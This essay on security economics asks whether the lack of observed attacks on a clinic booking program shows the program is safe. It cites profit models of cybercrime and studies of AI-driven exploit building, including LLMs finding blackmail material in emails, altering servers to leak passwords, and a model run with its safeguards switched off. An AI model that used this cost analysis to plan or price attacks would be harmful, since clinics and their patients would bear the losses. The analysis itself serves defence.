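Another objection is that finding these flaws did not take an exceptional model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, explained its role and showed it to eight smaller or cheaper models. All eight found the flaw. Only one of eight worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another described the code as robust. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws and so has an interest in the conclusion that the choice of model matters little.

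The score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds. When Fort later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, only one correctly called it safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable will catch every real flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models were also given hints about where to look and what to look for.

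AISLE answered in *System Over Model* with a test in which small models scanned whole programs instead of hand-picked excerpts. The models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw and discovered new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. An outside check, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, partly supports these results. clearbluejar ran AISLE's tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely downloadable models. They found the flaw, but among so many false alarms that a person could easily have missed it.

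David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled experiment. They gave three models the file that contained a known flaw but no hint about the flaw. Each model made three attempts at each of six flaws, for a total of 54 attempts. Six attempts succeeded, four on the FreeBSD flaw and two on an FFmpeg flaw involving a newer video format. All nine attempts at the OpenBSD flaw failed, as did all nine at the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. The models usually focused on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Nine failures in nine attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 28 per cent, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The models also had read-only tools and a limited budget. The one listed as Claude Opus 4.7 has an identifier from May 2025, so it may have been an older model.

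These results suggest that the flaws survived for different reasons. The FreeBSD flaw is easy to see. In David and Gervais's experiment, the best of the three models found it in all three attempts. Since it stayed in place for 17 years, probably either no skilled person had read that function with an attack in mind, or someone had and kept quiet. The success of small models therefore weakens premise 1, because it shows that an easily found flaw can go unreported for 17 years. The OpenBSD flaw is hard to see even with the right file open, so skilled people may well have looked straight at it and missed it.

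A single AI search did not find all the flaws either. Fort reports in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that after FreeBSD had fixed the flaws from Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic and AISLE each received credit for three more in the same release cycle. The two companies' findings did overlap in OpenSSL, where Anthropic's only credited flaw in the April 2026 release was one that AISLE had reported and fixed 63 days earlier.

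### Scrutiny that makes silence informative

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found the flaw. The company behind the booking program could measure this by planting 20 flaws like the clinic flaw in a copy of the program and asking a team to look for them. If the team finds 18, its searches catch about 90 per cent of such flaws, and an empty result on the real program would lower the manager's estimate from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the team finds two, an empty result would lower it only to 47 per cent. The team should also examine a clean copy, as in Fort's test with the repaired function, to show that it doesn't report flaws where there are none.

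Without such a test, the manager can still ask what the searchers did. They need to have examined the code that handles booking requests since it last changed, because an earlier search could have approved code that later became dangerous, as happened in FFmpeg. Their method has to suit the flaw. Years of fuzzing are good evidence against crashes that random input can cause, but poor evidence against a request that returns the wrong patient's file without crashing. A second search adds most when it uses a different method from the first. The searchers must also have had a reason to report what they found, which the group in RAND's study lacked.

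By these standards, a lack of reported serious flaws is informative for Chrome or curl, where many skilled people search with several methods and publish the results, but much less so for a printer or a booking program. Better searches are now possible at low cost. Provos estimates that one AI investigation of a moderately sized program costs $30 to $150. In one such investigation, a freely downloadable model running on its maker's computers found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without any steering, although Provos needed a stronger model to work out how serious it was.

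## Why criminals leave many usable weaknesses alone

Premise 2 is that anyone who found the clinic flaw would have used it. Criminals who want money would have done so only if the attack was profitable. Researchers in the economics of computer security have modeled this decision, and their models imply that such criminals should ignore many weaknesses they could exploit.

### An attack on many people has to pay on average

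In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm. A survey they cite found that 90 per cent of people used the same password for several accounts and 20 per cent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. In September 2010, 58 per cent of Windows users still had Windows XP, which was almost nine years old. Yet, according to estimates, fewer than 5 per cent of users had an account hijacked each year.

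People often say that security is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley accept this for somebody with a personal enemy who will try everything. Most criminals on the internet, however, send the same attack to a great many people without knowing which of them are weak. They pay for the attempts that fail as well as for those that succeed, so the attack has to make a profit over everyone it reaches:

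average profit = chance that no bank blocks the theft × total expected gain from everyone attacked − cost of attacking them all

The expected gain from one person is the chance that the attack works on that person, multiplied by what the criminal could take.

Their best-known example is a bank customer who has $100 in an account and uses the dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 per cent of customers choose such a password, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1 per cent, and that it could find the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, all three hold for one customer in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A thief who tries a million customers gets into one account and makes $100, or a hundredth of a cent per customer. Every thief who uses the method gets into the same account, so 100 thieves would make an average of $1 each, far less than it costs to find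 out a million dogs' names.

The percentages are invented, and the three conditions may be correlated, since people who are careless about passwords may also post a lot online. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, each thief still gets only a tenth of a cent per customer.

The customer with the dog is safe because few other people have the same habit. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everybody can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. The 400 clinics don't have this protection because they all run the same program with the same flaw, so an exploit that works on one probably works on them all. If attacking them doesn't pay, it must be because there is too little to take or because taking it costs too much.

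A criminal may also ignore a weakness because another attack is easier. Researchers found a way to make European shop terminals accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves did not need it, because the same terminals accepted American cards, which did not have that protection. Any absence of attacks on the PIN system was therefore partly due to American cards being easier to exploit, and attacks could have started once those cards improved.

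### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

An attacker has a one-time fixed cost to find a vulnerability and build the exploit, however many targets follow. The attacker also has a per-target cost, for example to research each victim or negotiate each ransom. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley counts an attack as worthwhile only if the average gain exceeds the total cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He argues that this total is never zero, because if any attack were free, criminals would aim it at everybody all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

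A scalable attack is one whose cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. In Herley's notation, where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets, C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). The cost of a non-scalable attack grows in proportion to N.

Suppose an exploit for the booking program has a fixed cost of $10,000. If a script can then attack each clinic for $1, attacking 200 clinics costs $10,200 and attacking all 400 costs $10,400, or 2 per cent more. If each clinic instead takes $500 worth of somebody's time, the totals are $110,000 and $210,000, so attacking the second 200 clinics costs almost as much as attacking the first 200.

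According to Herley, most kinds of attack, unlike mass phishing and worms, don't scale because they need some work on each victim. His examples include emails written for one reader, passwords guessed from research into a person's life, and anything that requires standing near the victim's computer. Scalable attacks are also hard to miss, and one that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competitors. People therefore notice the attacks that scale, and may underestimate how many others are possible.

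*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010) describes a spam campaign that reached 350 million people and would have broken even at a cost of $2,800. With the same money, an attacker who spends one hour at the minimum wage on each victim reaches 386 people, and has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to do as well as the spammer. Making the spam more personal doesn't help much either. Even if it raised the response 4.5 times, the spammer could spend only about two thousandths of a cent more per message, and one second of a minimum-wage worker's time costs a hundred times that.

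Attackers who work on victims one at a time therefore need rich victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the paper by Herley that Roitzsch discusses, adds that the wealth must be both visible and concentrated among a few people, as it often is. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker does better by ignoring nearly everyone.

### Finding the few targets that pay

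The target density is the share of a population that an attacker could attack at a profit. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) calculates when attacking everybody is profitable. At a density of 1 per cent, the attacker fails 99 times for every success, so the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

A criminal who can't expect such gains has to pick out promising targets by outward signs, such as their size, location or line of business. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives an example in which 1 target in 10,000 is viable, meaning that it would yield a profit, and 1 attack in 20 has to succeed. In a population of a million firms, 100 are then viable. Even if all 100 show the sign, the criminal can afford only 2,000 attacks, so at most 1,900 of the other 999,900 firms may show it. That is 0.19 per cent of them, compared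 with 100 per cent of the viable firms. The sign therefore has to be about 500 times more common among viable firms than among the rest. (Herley gets exactly 500 by dividing 1/20 by 1/10,000, a shortcut that works well when both numbers are small.)

Few signs are that good. Herley mentions mammograms, which flag about 94 per cent of women who have breast cancer and 6.5 per cent of those who don't. The ratio of the two rates is only 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples.

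A sign that works well when viable targets are common can be nearly useless when they are rare. Herley takes one that is right 90 per cent of the time at a density of 1 in 100, and calculates that at 1 in 100,000 it would be right 0.09 per cent of the time. This figure is too low, because his shortcut breaks down for probabilities as high as 90 per cent. Counting firms gives a better one:

| Firms in a population of one million | Density 1 in 100 | Density 1 in 100,000 |
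|---|---|---|
| Viable firms, all showing the sign | 10,000 | 10 |
| Other firms showing the sign | 1,111 | 1,122 |
| Chance that a firm with the sign is viable | 90% | 0.9% |

The chance of success falls about a hundredfold rather than a thousandfold. Herley's conclusion still holds after this correction, because an attacker who needs one in 20 attacks to succeed can't make a living if only one in 113 does.

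Better signs of who is viable would help, but an attacker learns them from past victims, and there are hardly any to learn from when viable users are rare. In one of Herley's calculations, 2,000 out of 200 million users are viable, a success earns 100 times what an attack costs, and the attacker can tell a viable user from a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. The attacker profits most by attacking only 80 of the 2,000, because finding the others would mean paying for too many failed attacks. In another calculation, every user is vulnerable to one of 10,000 different attacks, each of which works on 1 user in 10,000, yet fewer than 1 per cent of users become victims.

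Attackers with little money have to be even more careful. Suppose an attack costs $20 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and a success earns far more than $20,000. The attack is profitable on average, but someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of spending it all before finding the first victim. When several attackers look for victims in the same population, *Small World* finds that they extract less in total than one attacker would alone, and that the loss grows as the density of victims falls.

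Herley uses the same reasoning to explain why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. A scammer can send millions of emails for almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes time. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off nearly everyone who would have seen through the fraud later, so the scammer spends that time on the people most likely to pay.

Part of the search is easier for a software flaw than in these examples. A scanning program may be able to list every server that runs the booking program, so the attacker knows where the exploit should work. The scan doesn't show which clinics would pay to keep their records private. But if one clinic in ten would pay, and one attack in 20 has to succeed for the attacker to break even, the attacker can try them all. A manager who relies on low target density therefore has to know something about how willing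 the clinics are to pay.

### Turning access into money

Monetisation means turning access to a system into money the attacker can keep. Herley thinks people badly underestimate how difficult this is. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse, often without knowing where it came from. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank starts to cancel them. Mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords, which helps to explain why stolen bank logins reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts.

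Other kinds of access paid even less. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals who sold access to infected computers got 10 to 18 cents per machine in rich countries. Herley also describes how attackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley argues that anyone who tried to make money from the break-in would probably have been disappointed.

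A thief with 400 clinics' appointment books would have had the same trouble in those years, because the records are valuable to the patients and the clinics, but the thief would have needed a buyer. An extortionist doesn't need one, because the victim pays. In 2014, Herley mentioned ransomware as a possible strategy that worked best against people without good backups. Ransomware's later growth made many kinds of access worth more, even though the flaws that provided the access hadn't changed.

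### What an exploit is worth to a thief

How much a criminal should spend on finding a flaw depends on more than the gain and cost per target. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate this amount for a thief who uses one unreported flaw to rob one organisation after another. Each theft may expose the flaw, and the thief stops earning from it once the defenders repair it.

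Let s be the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the penalty in dollars, and x the chance that the theft exposes the flaw. Assume for now that there are unlimited targets, all alike. The value V of the exploit follows in three steps:

1. One theft earns s × L − c × F on average.
2. After it, the flaw is still secret with probability 1 − x, and the exploit is then worth as much as before. So V = (s × L − c × F) + (1 − x) × V.
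3. Solving for V gives V = (s × L − c × F) / x.

Dividing by x is the same as multiplying by the average number of thefts before exposure, which is ten if x is 10 per cent.

For the clinics, suppose that a theft succeeds 80 per cent of the time and brings in $5,000 when it does, that 1 per cent of thefts lead to a conviction, and that the thief counts a conviction as a loss of $100,000. Each theft then earns $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000 on average. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure per theft, the exploit is worth $30,000, so a thief profits on average only if the fixed cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit is less than that.

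| Case | Average earnings per theft | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of exposure 20% instead of 10% | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Chance of success 40% instead of 80% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of conviction 3% instead of 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Each theft also takes $2,500 of work | $500 | $5,000 |

The last row adds a per-target cost, which the original formula leaves out. This cost has the largest effect in the table because the thief pays it at every clinic.

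In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief deciding whether to build an exploit adds up the earnings from every organisation that uses the same program. A clinic whose records would earn the thief only $3,000 may therefore still be attacked with an exploit that costs $20,000, because the exploit is worth building if the total earnings are $30,000.

The number of real targets is limited. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the thief rarely gets through more than a few dozen clinics anyway, but the limit matters when exposure is unlikely. If nobody at the clinics reads the logs and x is only 0.1 per cent, the formula gives $3 million. With only 400 clinics to rob once each, the exploit is worth about $990,000, which is still 33 times the starting value. Poor detection therefore weakens the manager's argument in two ways, because it hides past thefts and makes a theft more profitable.

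A thief who expects the defenders to repair the flaw quickly can instead automate the attack and rob many organisations at once. Schechter and Smith assume that each extra target then adds to the risk of losing the whole haul, because many break-ins are easier to notice than a few and every sale or ransom payment leaves a trail. If each clinic holds the same loot and adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief earns most by stopping at about 50 clinics, with an even chance of keeping everything, and leaves the other 350 alone even though the exploit would work on them too.

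### Why attackers keep their old exploits

A criminal who already has a working exploit has less reason to build another. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) starts from this observation. An exploit's profit is the number of machines it still works on times the revenue per machine, minus its cost. As people update their software, the exploit works on fewer machines. In the model, the attacker builds a new exploit only when its profit would exceed what the old ones still earn.

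Suppose each compromised machine is worth 10 cents to an attacker, and a new exploit would cost $20,000 to build and work on 700,000 machines. It would bring in $70,000, or $50,000 after costs. If the attacker's old exploit still works on 600,000 machines, it earns $60,000 without any new spending, so the attacker keeps using it. Once updates cut that number to 300,000, the old exploit earns only $30,000 and the new one is worth building. As long as the old exploit earns more, the new vulnerability goes unused even if the attacker knows about it.

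To test the model, Allodi and Massacci used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers from July 2009 to July 2012. The records covered 120 vulnerabilities in 48 programs. For computers that had received one attack, they checked whether a later attack on the same program used the same vulnerability or a newer one, and how many days passed between the attacks.

Repeat attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common in every category of software. An attack on a different vulnerability became more likely than a repeat only about 800 days after the first attack, and the old vulnerability still accounted for about 20 per cent of attacks after almost three years. New exploits arrived sooner for software that the researchers expected to be updated more often. The median delay was 117 days for server software, 214 days for Internet Explorer and 454 days for plug-ins such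 as Flash Player.

In one exception, attackers made heavy use of two vulnerabilities in the same version of Internet Explorer, although the model predicts that one should have been enough. The published exploits were almost the same program with different variable names, so the second had taken very little work to write. Both were unreliable, and having two raised the chance that one would work.

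The data are a limited test of attackers' motives. They track victims' machines rather than attackers, so the first and second attacks on a computer may have come from different people. They include only attacks that Symantec recognised, so they omit stealthy ones. All 120 vulnerabilities had been attacked at least once, so the study shows how attackers divided their effort among the flaws they used, but gives only indirect evidence of why they never used others. For server software, the evidence did not support the prediction that attackers wait for a new version before using a new vulnerability.

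### What the profit models leave out

The models show that a lack of profit can explain a lack of attacks, but not that it does so for any particular flaw. Apart from Allodi and Massacci's data, most of the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance that robbing a clinic would expose the flaw. To use the models, the manager would have to estimate what the clinic's records are worth to a criminal and what each step of the attack costs.

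If criminals haven't used the flaw because the attack would lose money, the clinics have some protection from them. But then nine years without an observed attack are almost no evidence of whether the flaw works, since these criminals would have left it alone either way.

The models explicitly exclude attackers who want something other than money, such as a saboteur who wants to close the clinics whatever the patient records would sell for. Florêncio and Herley leave out attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and intelligence services' long campaigns against chosen targets. Allodi and Massacci set aside "dedicated" attackers, who want to get into one particular system and may build a new exploit just to do so. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists gain from the damage itself, even if they steal nothing, and probably feel they have less to lose if caught. A competitor can gain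 from one victim's losses, so it doesn't need to spread the cost of an exploit over many victims.

The models' results also hold only for the costs assumed, and a lower cost can turn a loss into a profit. In the last row of the table on the value of an exploit, each theft requires $2,500 of work and the exploit is worth $5,000. If the exploit costs $20,000 to build, no sensible thief will build it. If the work per clinic falls to $100, because of AI or for any other reason, each theft earns $2,900 and the exploit is worth $29,000. The thief now makes $9,000 on average, even if the flaw and the cost of building the exploit stay the same.

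## Which attack costs AI lowers and which it does not

AI could cut the work per clinic as sharply as in the thief example, but it doesn't lower every cost of an attack equally. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examined the question for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents. They start from a formula for an attacker who wants money:

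value of the attack = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

"Profit per exploit" is the average profit from using the exploit on one target, after per-target costs. The last term is the fixed cost. AI can therefore make an attack worthwhile by lowering either the per-target costs or the fixed cost.

### Two thresholds

Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal expects one in 100 of the 400 clinics to pay $5,000, for an average of $50 per clinic and $20,000 in total. If finding the flaw and building the exploit costs $40,000 in specialist time, the criminal loses $20,000. If an AI agent does the same work for $2,000, the criminal makes $18,000.

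The fixed cost also determines how many users a program needs before it is worth attacking. If each victim yields $50, an attacker needs 800 victims to recover the cost of a $40,000 exploit, but only 40 for a $2,000 exploit. Carlini and colleagues use this to explain why attackers rarely target little-used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

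The per-target cost sets a separate threshold. Suppose the clinics ignore standard threats, so the criminal has to read each clinic's files and write a demand to fit. This takes $40 of labour per victim and yields $30 on average. The criminal loses $10 on every clinic, and attacking more clinics only adds to the loss. Even a free exploit would not help. The attack can pay only if the per-target cost falls below $30, and even then the fixed cost has to be low enough:

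| Result of attacking 400 clinics that yield $30 each | Fixed cost $40,000 | Fixed cost $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-target cost $40 | −$44,000 | −$6,000 |
| Per-target cost $1 | −$28,400 | +$9,600 |

Only the combination of two low costs makes money. A forecast about the clinics therefore needs evidence on both.

This attacker can tolerate some mistakes by the AI. If one exploit in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attack brings in about a tenth less.

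### Reading each victim's files

Most ransomware treats all victims alike, because a criminal with thousands of victims has no time to search for the document each would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tested whether LLMs could find such documents. They used the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of an American energy company.

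The first task was to find passwords. A conventional tool, Google's Sensitive Data Protection, found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 per cent of those it reported were real. An LLM found more than 600, and over 95 per cent of those it reported were real. The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable LLMs cost about $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. The researchers calculated that the LLM was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

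A second task was closer to tailored extortion. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. Without any hint, it correctly reported that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, which is about as much as the $40 of human labour in the clinic example.

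These results are from May 2025, and the models are now several generations old. The emails are much older, from a time when people emailed passwords more often, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the number of passwords. Prices were already falling quickly. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the test, cost less than a hundredth of the original GPT-4's launch price and was better at finding the passwords. If the price of the harder task has since fallen tenfold, a criminal can search a mailbox for blackmail material for a few dollars.

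The same paper reports that LLMs can adapt an attack to different systems. Given one set of instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered five different web server programs so that they would pass on their users' passwords. A person would have had to study each program first, and the need for that work had protected unusual systems.

### Finding flaws in software with few users

Carlini and colleagues tested the other half of the formula by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The search cost $270, or $90 per high-severity vulnerability.

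The researchers concluded that such attacks were not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for flaws of this type, so a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth far less. The model also could not write exploits for the flaws it found, so an attacker would still have needed a skilled person to write them. The researchers reported the confirmed flaws to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

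The checking has since become easier. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the possible flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in 281 open-source projects, and 91 per cent were real. In the extension test, 35 per cent were. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the software was different and the 1,900 were probably among the model's best candidates.

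The evidence is less clear on how much cheaper the search itself has become. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose after Mythos Preview appeared, and in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing credit for such searches at the time, so some of the rise may come from spending rather than a better model. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that the flaw will be serious.

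### Building the exploit

The evidence of a sudden fall in cost is strongest for building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of this skill, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

The best-known test used 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found the crashes, and Firefox's developers had since fixed the underlying flaws. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the model made five attempts per group, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts (72 per cent) and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

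The test was easier than a real attack on Firefox because each attempt started from a known crash and the test version lacked the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

An outside test called ExploitBench left more defences in place. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 21 of them. No other model did this with the same tools, although one did it twice with special tools of its own. Control of V8 is roughly control of a single browser tab, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's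 outer sandbox. In a separate case, Mythos Preview got past the outer sandbox too, by combining four flaws.

Anthropic has also published what some exploits cost. The Linux figures come from the report on Mythos Preview by Carlini and colleagues, and the Windows figures from Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. ("N-day" is the trade's name for a vulnerability that is already public but that many users have not yet fixed.)

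| Starting point | Result | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| One published Linux flaw | Working exploit in half a day | Under $1,000 |
| A published Linux flaw, combined with a second one | Working exploit in under a day | Under $2,000 |
| 21 recently fixed Windows flaws | Working exploits for 8 of them | $15,700 in total |

Professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. The costs in the table exclude the wages of the people who set up the tests and the cost of finding the flaws, which were already public. Somebody attacking the booking program would have to pay to find a flaw, but this should cost much less than the nearly $20,000 Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, because the program is far smaller than OpenBSD. The total could plausibly be a few thousand dollars, below the $20,000 threshold in the first clinic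 example.

The Windows test also casts doubt on Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which are a professional version of the argument from missing attacks. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". The ratings are calibrated to human researchers, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so they may be wrong for AI agents even if they were right for people.

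Training is another fixed cost, because a person used to need years of practice before building a first exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers without formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares this with the spread of ready-made hacking tools, which increased the number of possible attackers by letting people who understood little about computers carry out attacks. Schneier expects AI to increase that number much faster.

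How soon criminals benefit depends on which models they can use. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, its public models were weaker. The public model Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards switched off, built two exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, while Mythos Preview built eight. Opus 4.8 built none from the 21 Windows fixes. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

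Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that make it impossible unless the attacker finds another flaw. They expect the first kind to lose much of its value, because a model works through the steps quickly and does not get bored. The second kind still matters. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of defence prevented it from exploiting any of them.

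### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Some organisations are safe more because attacks are expensive for criminals than because their own defences are strong. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

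The managers of such organisations apparently expect no attack, or expect that one would do little damage. Murphy and Stone think the first expectation was mostly reasonable before AI, because an attack needed a skilled person at many of its steps, such people were scarce (partly because software companies paid them well for legal work), and the police sometimes caught attackers. AI weakens all three reasons, so an organisation can lose its protection without changing anything.

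The argument depends on whether a shortage of skilled labour limited attacks. Murphy and Stone infer that it did because there are many more vulnerable companies than attacks. But that gap would also exist if most companies had nothing a criminal could sell or hold to ransom. If attacking a clinic would yield $30 and the work costs $40, cheaper labour exposes the clinic, but if the attack would yield nothing, cheaper labour makes no difference to a criminal who wants money. The clinics' manager would need to know which case applies.

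Murphy and Stone also consider whether attackers hold back because very damaging attacks would force governments to respond. They doubt that this restraint would last with AI, because a larger number of attackers would find it harder to coordinate, and attackers are bad at predicting damage. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

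AI can also help defenders, for example by finding flaws before criminals do. Murphy and Stone counter that this does little for an organisation that takes months to install a fix. Such delays are a serious problem for the clinics, where 400 separate owners would each have to update their own copy. Some software makers can install fixes for their customers. In 2026 a researcher used AI to find a way to take over standard WordPress sites, and WordPress responded by forcing automatic updates, so even a neglected site could receive the fix if the update worked.

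### Where the effort goes in a large attack

Building an exploit is only one part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides an attack into seven stages and estimates the cost of each. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI, along with any other expenses. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year.

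| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the exploit and other malicious programs | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses the vulnerability | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting place on the system | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the programs from outside | 6.4% |
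| Actions on objectives | Steals, locks or destroys | 17.6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10 per cent of an attack's cost. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and reconnaissance in seven. Anthropic's results also show the largest fall in cost at the weaponisation stage. But if weaponisation became free, an attack with the average split of costs across stages would still cost about 64 per cent of its original cost. If AI made reconnaissance, weaponisation and exploitation each ten times cheaper, the figure would be about 42 per cent. Making the whole attack ten times cheaper requires large savings at nearly every stage.

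The shares come from a few experts' judgements about attacks that the researchers chose because they were exceptionally damaging, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. The shares would be different for a simple theft from a clinic. The team's own AI results are also out of date. It tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises, and concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's simulated network at a median cost of $168, which shows that AI now lowers the cost of several stages at once, although that figure does not include the cost of hiding from a security team.

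### Reaching the vulnerable system

An exploit is useful only to an attacker who can reach the faulty program. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from a security consultancy, argues that discussions of AI attacks often leave out this requirement. Anyone can send requests to a program that faces the internet, but to reach one inside a company's network, an attacker needs a password, a computer already inside, or another flaw. The essay notes that if a computer has no connection to another part of the network, a better prompt does not create one.

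The cheap Linux and Windows exploits in the table give full control of a computer only to somebody who can already run programs on it, so an outsider would need another way in first. AI models can also overlook such requirements when they rate a flaw's severity. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws that Mythos Preview had found and that were later added to the CVE list. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after review. The software's maintainers lowered one of the eight to 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password.

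The WordPress flaw shows how little protection remains when attackers can easily reach a program. An attacker could exploit it on a standard installation without a password. TrustedSec estimates that WordPress has half a billion installations and more than 20 years of scrutiny behind it, yet one researcher found the flaw by telling a team of AI agents to keep looking. TrustedSec expects most AI attempts to fail, but trying again now takes so few resources that an attacker loses little with each failure.

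The booking program accepts requests from the internet, so a criminal can attack it without first getting into a clinic's network. If only computers inside a clinic could reach the program, the criminal would have to spend $60 per clinic to get in. That would turn the average profit of $50 into a $10 loss, however cheap the exploit was. AI might lower the $60, for example by writing more convincing emails to receptionists. But TrustedSec points out that even a perfect email can't get a login out of a security key, a small device that confirms a login only on the genuine website. AI would therefore save the criminal much more at clinics that rely on passwords alone.

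### Cashing out, arrest and physical access

The seven stages end when the attacker has stolen or locked the data, but a criminal still has to get paid. In one 2025 experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of a logged-in page at an international bank and told it to send $500 to a particular recipient. The model navigated the menus and forms for about $3, replacing the labour of making the transfer by hand. But the bank asks customers to confirm any transfer to a new recipient by a second method, so a thief using the model would still have needed that confirmation.

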